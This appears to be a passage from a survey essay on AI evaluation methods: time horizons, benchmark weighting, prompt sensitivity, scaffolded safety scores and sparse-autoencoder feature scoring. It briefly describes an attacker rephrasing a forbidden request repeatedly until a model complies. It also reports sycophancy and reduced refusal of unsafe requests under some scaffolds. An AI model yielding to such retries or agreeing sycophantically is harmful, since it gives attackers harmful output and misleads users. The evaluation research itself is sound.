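Putting a 99% success rate into the formula gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds. If $\beta$ were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the horizon would be about a minute. METR does not report this number because it would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Estimating it properly would take enough tasks of each length to observe failures that happen 1% of the time. METR estimates that this requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, which is more than the whole early 2026 suite contained.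 A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A model that fails 1% of the time passes 300 independent tasks in a row with probability $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, so a perfect record on 300 tasks is fairly good evidence of a failure rate below 1%.

Running 30 tasks ten times each is no substitute for using more distinct tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, on tasks close to its time horizon, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures therefore depend largely on the task. If a suite lacks the kind of task a model fails, repeating the other tasks will not reveal the problem.

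Estimating a 99% time horizon also requires errors in the tasks to be much rarer than 1%. If 2% of tasks were broken, so that even a correct solution failed, no model could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon would be zero for every model. The same errors would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends come from the same fitted curve. And since it concerns growth, it is little help in estimating how long a task a model can do with 99% reliability today.

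### When rankings survive reweighting

Suppose system A leads system B by $d_i$ points on unit $i$. If the weights change from $w_i$ to $w_i'$, A's overall lead changes by at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i' - w_i| \times \big(\max_i d_i - \min_i d_i\big).$$

The first factor is the share of weight that moves from some units to others. The second is how much A's lead varies between units. If A's overall lead is larger than the product of the two, the ranking cannot change. In the opening example, switching from frequency to uniform weights moves 61% of the weight and the leads differ by 38 points, so A's overall lead of 0.15 points could shift by up to 23 points.

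By contrast, reweighting had little effect on a recent benchmark of design work. *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI systems on 211 tasks that involved making presentations, graphics, animations or websites. Half of the score depends on meeting stated requirements, and the other half rates the quality of the content, organization, visuals and delivery. Visuals count for 50% of the quality rating and delivery for 10%. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the four areas equal weight, total scores rose by 0.4 to 2.2 points and the ranking of the nine systems did not change.

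The largest reported change in score, 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, came from converting ratings to points differently while leaving the weights unchanged. The new conversion gave more credit for good but not exceptional work. This helped the strongest systems most, so the ranking again stayed the same.

Their results also allow a test they did not report, which is to weight the four types of product equally instead of by number of tasks. This moves 12.6% of the weight between types. Qwen3.8-Max leads Kimi K3 by 1.25 points overall, and its lead ranges from −0.5 points on presentations to 4.5 on websites. Because that range is 5.0 points wide, the reweighting can change the overall lead by at most 0.126 × 5.0 = 0.6 points, so Qwen3.8-Max must stay ahead. Every other neighboring pair in the ranking must also keep its order. No score changes by more than 0.4 points.

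Ranking the systems by their lowest score on any type of product does change the order. Claude Opus 5.5 drops from third overall to fifth, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because it scores only 57.1 on websites. If the other types kept their relative shares, the weight on websites would have to rise from 28% to about 63% for Kimi K3.1 Pro to overtake Claude Opus 5.5 in a weighted average. None of these checks tests the judgments behind the scores, which were all made by one AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, that also finished first.

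In Ledneva and colleagues' comparison of DNA models, the weights change more than the opening section's rough bound suggested. Of the 100 tasks, 30 are on histone modifications (chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA) and 22 are on promoters (the regions where the reading of a gene starts). Together, these two of the 13 categories have 52% of the weight when tasks count equally and 15% when categories do. The rankings of the 40 models under the two weightings still had a correlation of 0.988.

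Some agreement is inevitable, because both averages use the same scores. If scores vary equally in every category and any two categories have correlation $\rho$ across models, the correlation between the uniform average over $n$ categories and an average with weights $w_i$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}{\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2}} .$$

For these categories, the correlation between the averages would be about 0.7 even if performance in different categories were uncorrelated. Reaching 0.988 requires a correlation between categories, $\rho$, of nearly 0.8. The averages agree mainly because models that are good at one category tend to be good at most others.

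The exceptions still matter to someone choosing a model for a particular job. Six different models lead at least one category. Enformer ranks near the middle overall but is the best of the 40 at three kinds of task, including predicting where certain regulatory proteins bind to DNA. Agreement between two averages also gives no information about tasks that neither includes. Twelve of the 13 categories concern organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and the other concerns viruses. Evo-1-131K, a large model trained on microbes without a nucleus, ranks near the bottom, and no reweighting of these categories could show how well it performs on bacteria.

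### Splitting one category into two

Uniform weighting depends on where an evaluator draws the lines between units. Dividing a category in two doubles its weight relative to every other category, even though the tasks and results are the same. With a weight exponent of $t$, dividing a unit into $k$ equal parts multiplies its relative weight by $k^{1-t}$. For two parts, this factor is 2 at $t = 0$ (uniform weighting), 1.41 at $t = 1/2$, and 1 at $t = 1$ (frequency weighting), the only exponent at which dividing a unit has no effect. If METR, which uses $t = 1/2$, divided a family of four tasks into two pairs, the family's total weight would rise from 2 to 2.83.

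Ledneva and colleagues list enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, and mouse enhancers as separate categories, though biologists could also defend combining them. Together the two categories have 2/13 of the weight in a uniform average (15.4%), but as a single category they would have 1/12 (8.3%). Listing them separately favors Enformer, which leads on enhancers and is practically tied for the lead on mouse enhancers.

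Splitting a unit can never improve the worst-case score, because at least one part does no better than the whole. An evaluator who wants a reassuring worst case can therefore merge a failing unit with a larger one that does well.

*VisualArtifactSpec* shows how grouping can affect weak systems more than strong ones. It groups its checks of stated requirements, and a system gets credit for a group only if it passes every check in it. Counting each check separately raised the score of last-place Claude Sonnet 5 by 3.1 points and that of GPT-6 Astra by only 0.2. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between first and last place shrank from 28.4 to 25.5 points. Whether partial credit is right depends on the use. A website that passes nine of ten checks may be nearly finished, or the failed check may mean that it loses its users' data.

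### Weights as incentives

A benchmark's weights also affect what developers build next. Haupt and colleagues model this as a game in which a benchmark designer publishes the weights and a developer then decides how much effort to put into activities such as training on more text or fine-tuning on worked examples. The developer weighs the expected gain in its score against the cost of the effort and the risk of a disappointing result.

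In the simplest case, each activity improves a single item. The item's improvability, $x$, is high when a little effort raises its score a lot. An item with weight $w$ then improves by $xw$. If two items have equal weights but one is four times as improvable, that one improves four times as much, regardless of which is more useful. Uniform weighting therefore directs effort toward items that are easy to improve.

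The designer wants the weights that do society the most good after subtracting the developer's costs. If $u$ is the social value of improving the item, $\sigma^2$ the variance of its score for a given amount of effort, and $r$ the developer's aversion to risk, the best weight is

$$w^* = u \,\frac{x}{x + r\sigma^2}.$$

An item's weight thus depends on its social value, improvability and variance. An item with $u = 1$, $x = 4$ and $r\sigma^2 = 1$ should get a weight of 0.8. If $x$ were 1 instead, the weight should be 0.5, and if the variance were also nine times as high, it should be 0.1. When one activity improves several items at once, the formula becomes $\mathbf{w}^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M\mathbf{u}$. The matrix $M$ shows which items improve together, and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of their scores.

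This rule reduces the weight of tests for rare, dangerous behavior when their scores are noisy, as they often are, or when the behavior is hard to train away. Only a high enough social value can make up for these reductions. The formula is meant to motivate developers, whereas an evaluator may need to decide whether a system is safe to release. For that decision, noise is a reason to collect more data, because giving the test less weight would hide the risk.

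Haupt and colleagues used the three properties to audit OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU. For social value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over and where they want to stay involved. They then had a language model match test questions to types of work. Only 6% of the matches were to activities where workers welcomed AI in both respects. In a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 math questions was rated worse for workers than at least one general-knowledge question.

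To measure improvability, they compared versions of a model with 4 billion parameters that had received different amounts of each kind of training. Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on 50% of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35%, and more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) on 14%. Improving performance on a typical question in the last group cost 29 times as much as on one in the first. Uniform weights would therefore favor skills that respond to fine-tuning. To measure variance, they compared eight training runs of a small model that differed only in their random starting point. Benchmarks with deliberately tempting wrong answers were the noisiest. One, HellaSwag, had about three times as much noise as MMLU after allowing for difficulty.

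The audit identifies questions that probably deserve less weight but does not calculate the best weights, which would require choosing a value for $r$ and a definition of social value. Its measure of value covers only workers' preferences and leaves out effects on safety. The models it used are far smaller than current ones, and it does not test whether developers respond to weights as the theory assumes.

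METR's time horizon could give developers a strong incentive to train on particular kinds of task. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and their topics were public. Solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, so a developer could move up the ranking by training on similar problems. The author does not accuse any company of doing this on purpose, since developers have commercial reasons to improve at the same skills. The effect on the chart is much the same either way, because the horizon grows fastest on the kind of work that developers are already trying to improve.

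## Prompts: scores across wordings, formats and repeated runs

Each task in a benchmark normally has one wording, but people could make the same request in many ways, and a model that succeeds with one wording may fail with another. Scoring each wording separately gives an average, a worst and a best score. A test with a single wording gives only one score within that range.

### Early measurements of the gap

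Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. For each of 53 tasks, they drew 10 formats at random and compared the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The gap between the average and the worst is smaller, about half as large if the average lies midway between the best and worst. Formatting also affected which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in another about 14% of the time.

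*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the scores and the ranking of models. The study covered 20 models and 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test instances, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using the average score over many prompts to measure robustness, and the score on the best prompt to choose a model to build a product on. But an average is a weak measure of robustness, because a model that scores 70% with every wording has the same average as one that scores 95% with half of them and 45% with the rest.

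In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) focused on the wording of each query that gave a model its lowest score. They wrote ten paraphrases of each query in a small benchmark and had a language model judge how often each tested model's answer beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. They took each model's lowest score among the 11 wordings of a query, then averaged those scores over all queries. Llama-2-70B-chat won 29.2% of comparisons on average but 9.4% with the worst wordings. Across the seven models, the worst-case score was 11 to 22 points below the average. Gemma-1.1-7B had the highest average, Llama-2-70B had the highest worst-case score, and Mistral-7B fell from fourth on average to last in the worst case.

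Models rarely agreed on which wording was worst. The three Llama models shared a worst wording for 2% of queries and the two Gemma models for 13%, not much more than the 0.8% and 9% expected if each model's worst wording were picked at random from the 11. Cao and colleagues conclude that bad wordings are mostly specific to a model, but with agreement this close to random, much of what made a wording the worst may have been chance. The lowest of 11 noisy scores is also too low on average, as is the lowest score among small groups. Repeating each wording several times would show how much of the gap is real.

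### Whether the gap has narrowed

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the right answers. For each kind of change, they scored each variant on a whole benchmark and measured the drop from the original wording to the worst variant. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open-weight models |
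|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1–9.4 |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4–21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8–14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0–1.2 |

The two commercial models, both from 2025, were much less sensitive to stray characters than the open-weight models, but about as sensitive to typos. GPT-5's score also fell more under paraphrasing than any open-weight model's, though it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of these drops may be variation between runs. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and its rewording may have made the questions clearer than a person's would.

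Part of the earlier gap came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the usual method picks the answer option the model rates most probable. Gemma-2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

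Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. This holds for accuracy over a whole test, but less so for single questions. In their study, people also graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 got the same verdict under every template for 86% of questions. It answered the other 14% correctly with at least one template and incorrectly with at least one, so accuracy with the best template for each question was 14 points higher than with the worst. Across all six benchmarks, with answers from GPT-4.1-mini included, this gap was 27 points. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed because switching templates corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

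The gap has narrowed for changes in layout, at least in the leading commercial models of 2025, and better scoring removes some of the remaining gap. There is no similar sign of progress on typos. The evidence does not establish a trend for the worst wording of each question, because Cao and colleagues measured wins against another model, while Hua and colleagues measured correct answers.

Training models to follow instructions raises average scores but leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact, according to earlier findings cited in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026). Developers can still look for better prompts, and across 132,000 prompt variations, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable when the style changed. Some of this link is unavoidable, since a prompt that averages 98% cannot have many variants that score far lower.

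### Mean or maximum over prompts

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (October 2026) compared the mean and the maximum score over prompts in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*. They tested 26 small base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, at several stages of training on 80 tasks in four languages. They considered a method good if its scores rose as training continued, were well above chance and ranked the models consistently. Using several prompts was better than using one, but the choice between mean and maximum made little difference overall.

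The maximum did better on one criterion, putting the best model farther above chance, relative to the noise in the scores, in 80% of 672 comparisons. This advantage is partly arithmetic, because picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose a model guesses on 100 questions with four options each, and an evaluator tries five wordings. Each score averages 25%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the guesses are independent, the mean of the five scores averages 25%, but the highest averages about 30%, which is 5 points better than chance. With 1,000 questions, the highest would average about 26.6%.

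Qian and colleagues saw the same effect in their data. After very little training, the maximum was already 3.0 points above the mean, and at the end it was 5.3 points above. Their measure compared the maximum over several prompts with the chance level for a single prompt. A fairer baseline would be the maximum that a guessing model reaches over the same number of prompts.

### Changing the answer format

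Evaluators also choose whether a model picks from a list of answers or writes its own. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 matched questions in both formats and in two deployment setups, for 4,400 answers. The scores below are percentages of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Free text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
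| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Which model looked least sycophantic depended on the format. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in free text. On BBQ, about three quarters of the change came from questions where the passage does not contain the answer, which models nearly always pointed out in free text.

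A language model graded the free-text answers, so lenient grading could explain some of the gain. In a check of 200 answers, a second judge was stricter by a net 4 points. Gringras argues that correcting for this would strengthen the format effect, but lower free-text scores would shrink the three positive gaps. The gaps would not disappear, because the judges disagreed on about 2% of answers for BBQ and TruthfulQA and 10% for sycophancy, less than the gap in each case.

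The main experiment tested six models on 2,617 questions in each of four deployment setups, for a total of 62,808 evaluations. The pooled safety rate was 72.8% when the models answered directly. The other three setups used a scaffold, a program that organizes the model's work. The rate was 72.1% with a scaffold that had the model reason in steps, 72.2% with one that added a critic, and 65.5% with one called map-reduce, which split each request into parts and merged the results.

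Much of the map-reduce loss came from omitting the answer options, which reached at most 4% of the calls that worked on the parts. Including the options in those calls recovered 40–89% of the loss in the four models with a substantial drop. Switching to free text alone would have raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, so the loss seems to arise because the model must still pick an option at the end, based on work done without seeing the options.

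The result also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Pooling counts every question equally, so benchmarks with more questions have more weight. TruthfulQA has 817 of the 2,617 questions, and its 19.5-point drop accounts for about 6 of the 7.3 points lost. Counting the four benchmarks equally would reduce the loss to about 5 points.

### Whether to publish a composite safety score

Gringras concludes that evaluators should not combine these benchmarks into one safety score, largely because of a reliability coefficient of 0.000. In simplified form, the coefficient is

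$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mb}^2/n_b + \cdots}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ measures how much models differ in general safety, $\sigma_{mb}^2$ measures how much their relative standing changes between benchmarks, and $n_b$ is the number of benchmarks. The remaining terms cover differences between setups. A value near 1 means averaging over other benchmarks of the same sort would give a similar ranking of models.

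The estimate of $\sigma_m^2$ came out slightly below zero, which is impossible for a variance, so Gringras set it to zero. With only six models and four benchmarks, the 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0 to 0.752. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no reliability to fairly good reliability, and do not establish that a composite is meaningless. Gringras adds that the coefficient stays at zero with up to 12 benchmarks, but this is not further evidence, because adding benchmarks cannot change the coefficient once its numerator is zero.

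The claim that models' safety rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks is also too strong. When models answered directly, Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy most often. Judging from its pooled score, it was also safe on about 94% of the other questions, 9 points ahead of any other model. It would therefore rank first however heavily sycophancy was weighted against the other questions. Gemini 3 Pro ranks fifth of six overall but would rank second if sycophancy were excluded. It scored 6.0% on sycophancy, but most of its answers there contained no readable choice, and Gringras counted these as sycophantic. Among readable answers, it scored 31.2%.

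Treating disagreement between benchmarks as measurement error makes sense if the four benchmarks are a sample meant to represent safety in general. But if a buyer cares about exactly these four properties and has chosen weights for them, the disagreement is part of what the buyer wants to average. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the study, more cautiously limits the case for separate reporting to "at least for these benchmarks". It also discloses that its author built the tests with Opus 4.6, though the main conclusions hold without that model.

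The individual results are a better argument against relying on a composite alone. Map-reduce raised average resistance to sycophancy by 2.5 points, but lowered it by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 for Llama 4. On a fourth benchmark, where three quarters of the prompts call for an answer and one quarter for a refusal, map-reduce raised the average score by about 5 points. GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4 refused only 62.3% of unsafe ones, down from 88.1%. These results support publishing each component and its weight alongside any composite, but do not justify banning composites.

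### Success in any run and in every run

The same prompt can also give different results each time, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If each run is a unit, succeeding at least once in $k$ tries is the best-case score, often called pass@k, and succeeding every time is the worst-case score. For a task with success rate $p$ and independent runs, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{any}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{every}) = p^k .$$

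With a success rate of 90% and $k = 8$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.1^8$, or 99.999999%, while the chance of eight successes is $0.9^8$, or 43%. An evaluator could truthfully report that the same system almost always succeeds or that it fails more than half the time.

Runs are independent if one run's result does not change the chance of success in the next. For the calculation to apply to a whole test, the model must also have a 90% chance of success on every task. If it instead always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both scores are 90% however many times the test is run.

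Real systems usually fall between these extremes. For example, METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and never succeeded on another third. If its success rate on the remaining third is 50%, its overall average is also 50%. Over eight runs, it would succeed at least once on 67% of tasks and every time on 33%. If it instead had a 50% chance of success on every task, those figures would be 99.6% and 0.4%.

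The error always goes in this direction. If runs of a given task are independent but tasks have different success rates $p_i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_i^k] \ge \big(\mathbb{E}[p_i]\big)^k .$$

With an average of 90%, the every-run score for eight runs can therefore be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and the any-run score anywhere from 90% to almost 100%. To find the true values, an evaluator has to run each task several times and keep the results for each task separate.

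### Who meets the average and who meets the worst

When many people each ask once in their own words, their overall success rate is the average over wordings, weighted by how often people use each one. Studies that weight all paraphrases equally only approximate this, since hardly anyone may type some of those paraphrases. Some users do consistently worse than this average. A person who often makes typos may get lower scores on most requests, and a company that builds an untested template into its product may give all its customers a bad wording.

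Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B scored 9.4% when each query was scored on the worst of 11 wordings. Nobody would see this score in ordinary use, because a user would have to pick the worst wording for every query without knowing which it was. This lower limit matters most when someone is searching for failures. An attacker can rephrase a forbidden request and repeat it until the model complies, so even harmful answers that are rare for a particular query become a risk. If a model refuses 90% of such attempts, eight independent attempts have a 57% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

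The best case matters to users who can recognize a good answer. A programmer with reliable automatic tests can generate eight solutions and keep one that passes, so the any-run score is the right one for that use. If nobody checks the results, extra runs do not help, and a company that runs the same task unattended every night needs the every-run score.

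## Features inside a language model: failures on rare and on dominant ones

Researchers also score features, which are internal parts of language models. Some features are active thousands of times as often as others, so the choice of weights can determine which failures an evaluation reveals. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found failures mainly among rarely active features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found them among the features that contribute most to a model's activity.

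### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several hundred to several thousand long. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this list as a few active features from a much larger set. If $\phi(x)$ is the list for token $x$, the SAE computes the activation $f_i$ of each feature and then rebuilds the list from them:

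$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat\phi(x) = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, which leaves most features inactive. The matrix $W$ (the encoder) determines when a feature is active, and $d_i$ (its decoder direction) is what the feature adds to the rebuilt list. The SAE is trained to rebuild the list accurately with few active features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% active on any input. One feature might respond to words like "integral" and "algebra", and another to misspellings like "freind" and "recieve".

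### How a language model scores a description

SAE features come without labels, and there are too many for people to examine. Researchers therefore give a language model, the explainer, passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. A second model, the scorer, is given only this description and predicts the feature's behavior on new passages. In detection, it predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

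As Kim and colleagues point out, a low score doesn't show what went wrong. The feature may respond to unrelated things, or it may follow a clear pattern that the explainer missed.

The score for a feature's description also depends on the choice of test passages. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set would probably mention neither, so a scorer that always predicts "inactive" would be right every time, even with a wrong description. Most tests avoid this by including passages that activate the feature.

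### Firing rate and share of activation

A feature's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Firing rates are unequal partly because some things appear in text more often than others. Commas, for example, are far more common than the name of a particular chemical, so a feature for commas fires more often. Training makes the rates more unequal because the SAE's error is averaged over tokens, so a feature that helps on many tokens reduces the error more than one that helps on a few.

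Zhang and Wang found that in a typical BatchTopK SAE, about 0.3% of features are active on a given token, so the average feature fires on about 0.3% of tokens. The most frequent feature typically fires on 75% of tokens, 250 times the average.

Firing rate ignores how strongly a feature is active. Zhang and Wang instead use its mean share of total activation, which they call dominance:

$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}\right].$$

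Suppose one feature fires on half of all tokens and supplies 1% of the activation each time, while another fires on 2% of tokens and supplies 40%. The first fires 25 times as often, but its mean share of the activation across all tokens is 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for the second. The mean shares of all features add up to 1, so they can be used directly as weights.

In the median SAE, 3.3% of the features supply half of the total activation and 26.6% supply 90%. An average that counts all features equally therefore depends mostly on features that contribute little activation.

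### Features that a trained model cannot activate

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given direction inside the original model. The copy receives only the direction. Its reward is the highest cosine similarity between that direction and the original model's activations over the last 16 tokens it writes. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model, without using a language model to judge it.

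They then tested the model on features from an SAE not used in training. The model wrote eight texts for each feature and failed if none of them activated the feature above the SAE's threshold. It failed on 11.6% of a uniform sample of 1,998 features and on 34.1% of a sample of 2,000 that included more rare features. The second sample gives rare features more weight than uniform weighting does, as a negative weight exponent would.

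In the uniform sample, the model succeeded on 42% of the rarest tenth of features and 74% of the next tenth. Success rates in the other eight tenths ranged from 91% to 98%. The rarest fifth therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the 231 failures.

The kind of feature matters too. A blind labeling of the features by what their activating passages had in common gave these failure rates:

| What the feature responds to | Features | Failure rate |
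|---|---|---|
| A fixed template | 167 | 37.7% |
| Copies of earlier text | 32 | 34.4% |
| Formatted numbers | 55 | 27.3% |
| Lists and tables | 103 | 25.2% |
| Named people, places and things | 120 | 14.2% |
| Particular words | 818 | 4.5% |
| Topics | 191 | 1.6% |

The model does well on features that concern a word or topic and badly on those that depend on a position in some structure. More than half of the features in the table respond to particular words, so giving the seven kinds of feature equal weight would raise the failure rate from about 12% to 21%.

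A shortage of examples does not explain the failures. The 231 features fired a median of 2,760 times in a scan of 60.8 million tokens, and their strongest activations were typically 8.6 times the threshold. In a separate test, a language model that was shown 16 activating passages for each feature, instead of its direction, wrote text that activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter of features, compared with 62.4% for the trained model. A model can therefore write text that activates rare features, but the direction alone does not seem to convey the structure in which a feature fires.

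The failure rate depends on how failure is defined. If a text has to reach half of the feature's highest activation in ordinary text, 24.6% of the uniform sample fails. If it has to match that highest activation, 71.6% fails. Rarity predicts which features fail with an AUC of 0.85 under the original criterion, but only 0.58 under the strictest one, where most features fail and guessing would give 0.5. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' claim that tightening the criterion does not change which features fail is therefore too strong.

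A uniform average over features also depends on which SAE they come from, as well as on the model under test. The first SAE has about 131,000 features. On another with 2 million, the model succeeded on 18% of features in the rarest quarter and 79% in the most common one, or about 46% averaged over the four quarters. The model had been trained on directions from this larger SAE, but not on the features tested. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the larger SAE contains narrower features, but they did not test this.

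### Training on the failures

Giving rare groups more weight in training helped the bird classifiers described earlier, but it made this model worse. De Schamphelaere and colleagues continued training the model on real passages that activate the features it had missed. It learned to activate 26 of them but could no longer activate 304 others, so the failure rate rose from 11.6% to 25.5% on the uniform sample and from 34.1% to 65.2% on the sample weighted toward rare features.

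In a second attempt, they trained on 195 features from clusters of similar failures. The failure rate on those features rose from 87.7% to 90.8%, so the training did not help even on the features it used. Among 1,754 features outside the clusters, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 32.3%. Mixing in features that the model already handled limited that increase, to 22.9%, but did not fix any more of the failures.

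All of these attempts used supervised training, in which the model imitates given passages. Rewarding the model for success on rare features might still give better results. A developer who tracked only the rescued features in these attempts would have missed the much larger loss elsewhere.

### What weighting by firing rate would hide

De Schamphelaere and colleagues do not report a failure rate weighted by how often features fire, but their results allow an estimate. If each tenth of the features fired twice as often as the next rarer tenth, the rarest fifth would have 0.3% of the total weight. Its failures would add about 0.1 percentage points to the weighted failure rate, compared with 8.4 points when all features count equally.

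Weighting features by how often they fire would bring the overall failure rate close to the rate for common features. In a test with 128 features from each quarter of the rarity range, the failure rate was about 2% in the two most common quarters. The same model could therefore have a failure rate of roughly 2%, 11.6% or 34.1%, depending on whether the weights follow firing rate, treat features equally or favor rare ones. The 2% figure is an inference, and it would be higher if the model failed on a few features that fire almost constantly.

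Weighting can also change which descriptions look best. In that test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had one explainer describe features from real passages and from the trained model's texts. They scored each description on 20 passages that activate the feature and 20 that do not:

| Source of the description | Activating passages recognized | Other passages rejected | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
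| Real passages | 70.8% | 91.2% | 81.0% |
| Generated texts | 37.5% | 98.6% | 68.0% |

Descriptions from generated texts are too narrow, so they score lower than the others when activating and non-activating passages get equal weight. When passages are weighted by frequency, these descriptions score higher if fewer than about 18% of passages activate the feature. If only 1% do, their accuracy is 98.0%, against 91.0% for the others.

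The true break-even point is probably lower, because half of the non-activating passages were chosen to be near misses. Someone searching for every instance of a dangerous concept would still want the broader descriptions, since the narrow ones miss more than 60% of the cases.

### The features with the largest share

Zhang and Wang ranked the features of each SAE by mean share of activation, divided them into quarters and tested 20 features from each quarter. A small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote a short description of each feature based on the 20 passages that activated it most strongly. The same model then had to order three new passages, with high, medium and low activation, using only the description. A feature's score is the fraction of 20 such orderings that were entirely correct. Guessing would give one in six, or 17%.

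To do well on this ranking test, a description must explain how strongly a feature responds, as well as whether it responds. Zhang and Wang checked this with 80 artificial features, comparing each correct description with one that swapped high and medium activation. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, but for at most 22 on tests based only on whether a feature was active.

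They also set a 15-word limit on descriptions, because a long description can get a good score by listing several unrelated triggers. The descriptions still averaged about 23 words.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the top quarter of features scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The difference is statistically clear ($p = 7 \times 10^{-8}$) but small. The top quarter did worse in 65% of the SAEs. Many of the other 35% could be due to chance, because only 20 features represented the top quarter of each SAE.

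If the top quarter supplies between 75% and 90% of the activation, weighting features by their share of activation would lower the headline average by only an estimated 1.1 to 1.5 points compared with equal weights. This estimate treats all features within a quarter alike. The gap between the top quarter and the rest is larger in some groups of SAEs. In BatchTopK SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M, the top quarter scored 57.3%, 9.8 points below the rest.

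The result also varies with the type of SAE. The last column gives the median number of active features per token, as a percentage of the length of the model's activation vector.

| Type of SAE | Top quarter's score | Difference from the rest | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 5% |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 5% |
| PAnneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 21% |
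| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 33% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 53% |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 127% |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suggest that these SAEs were not sparse enough. A typical Gated SAE had more active features than numbers to represent, so each feature's share was tiny and a weak indicator of its importance.

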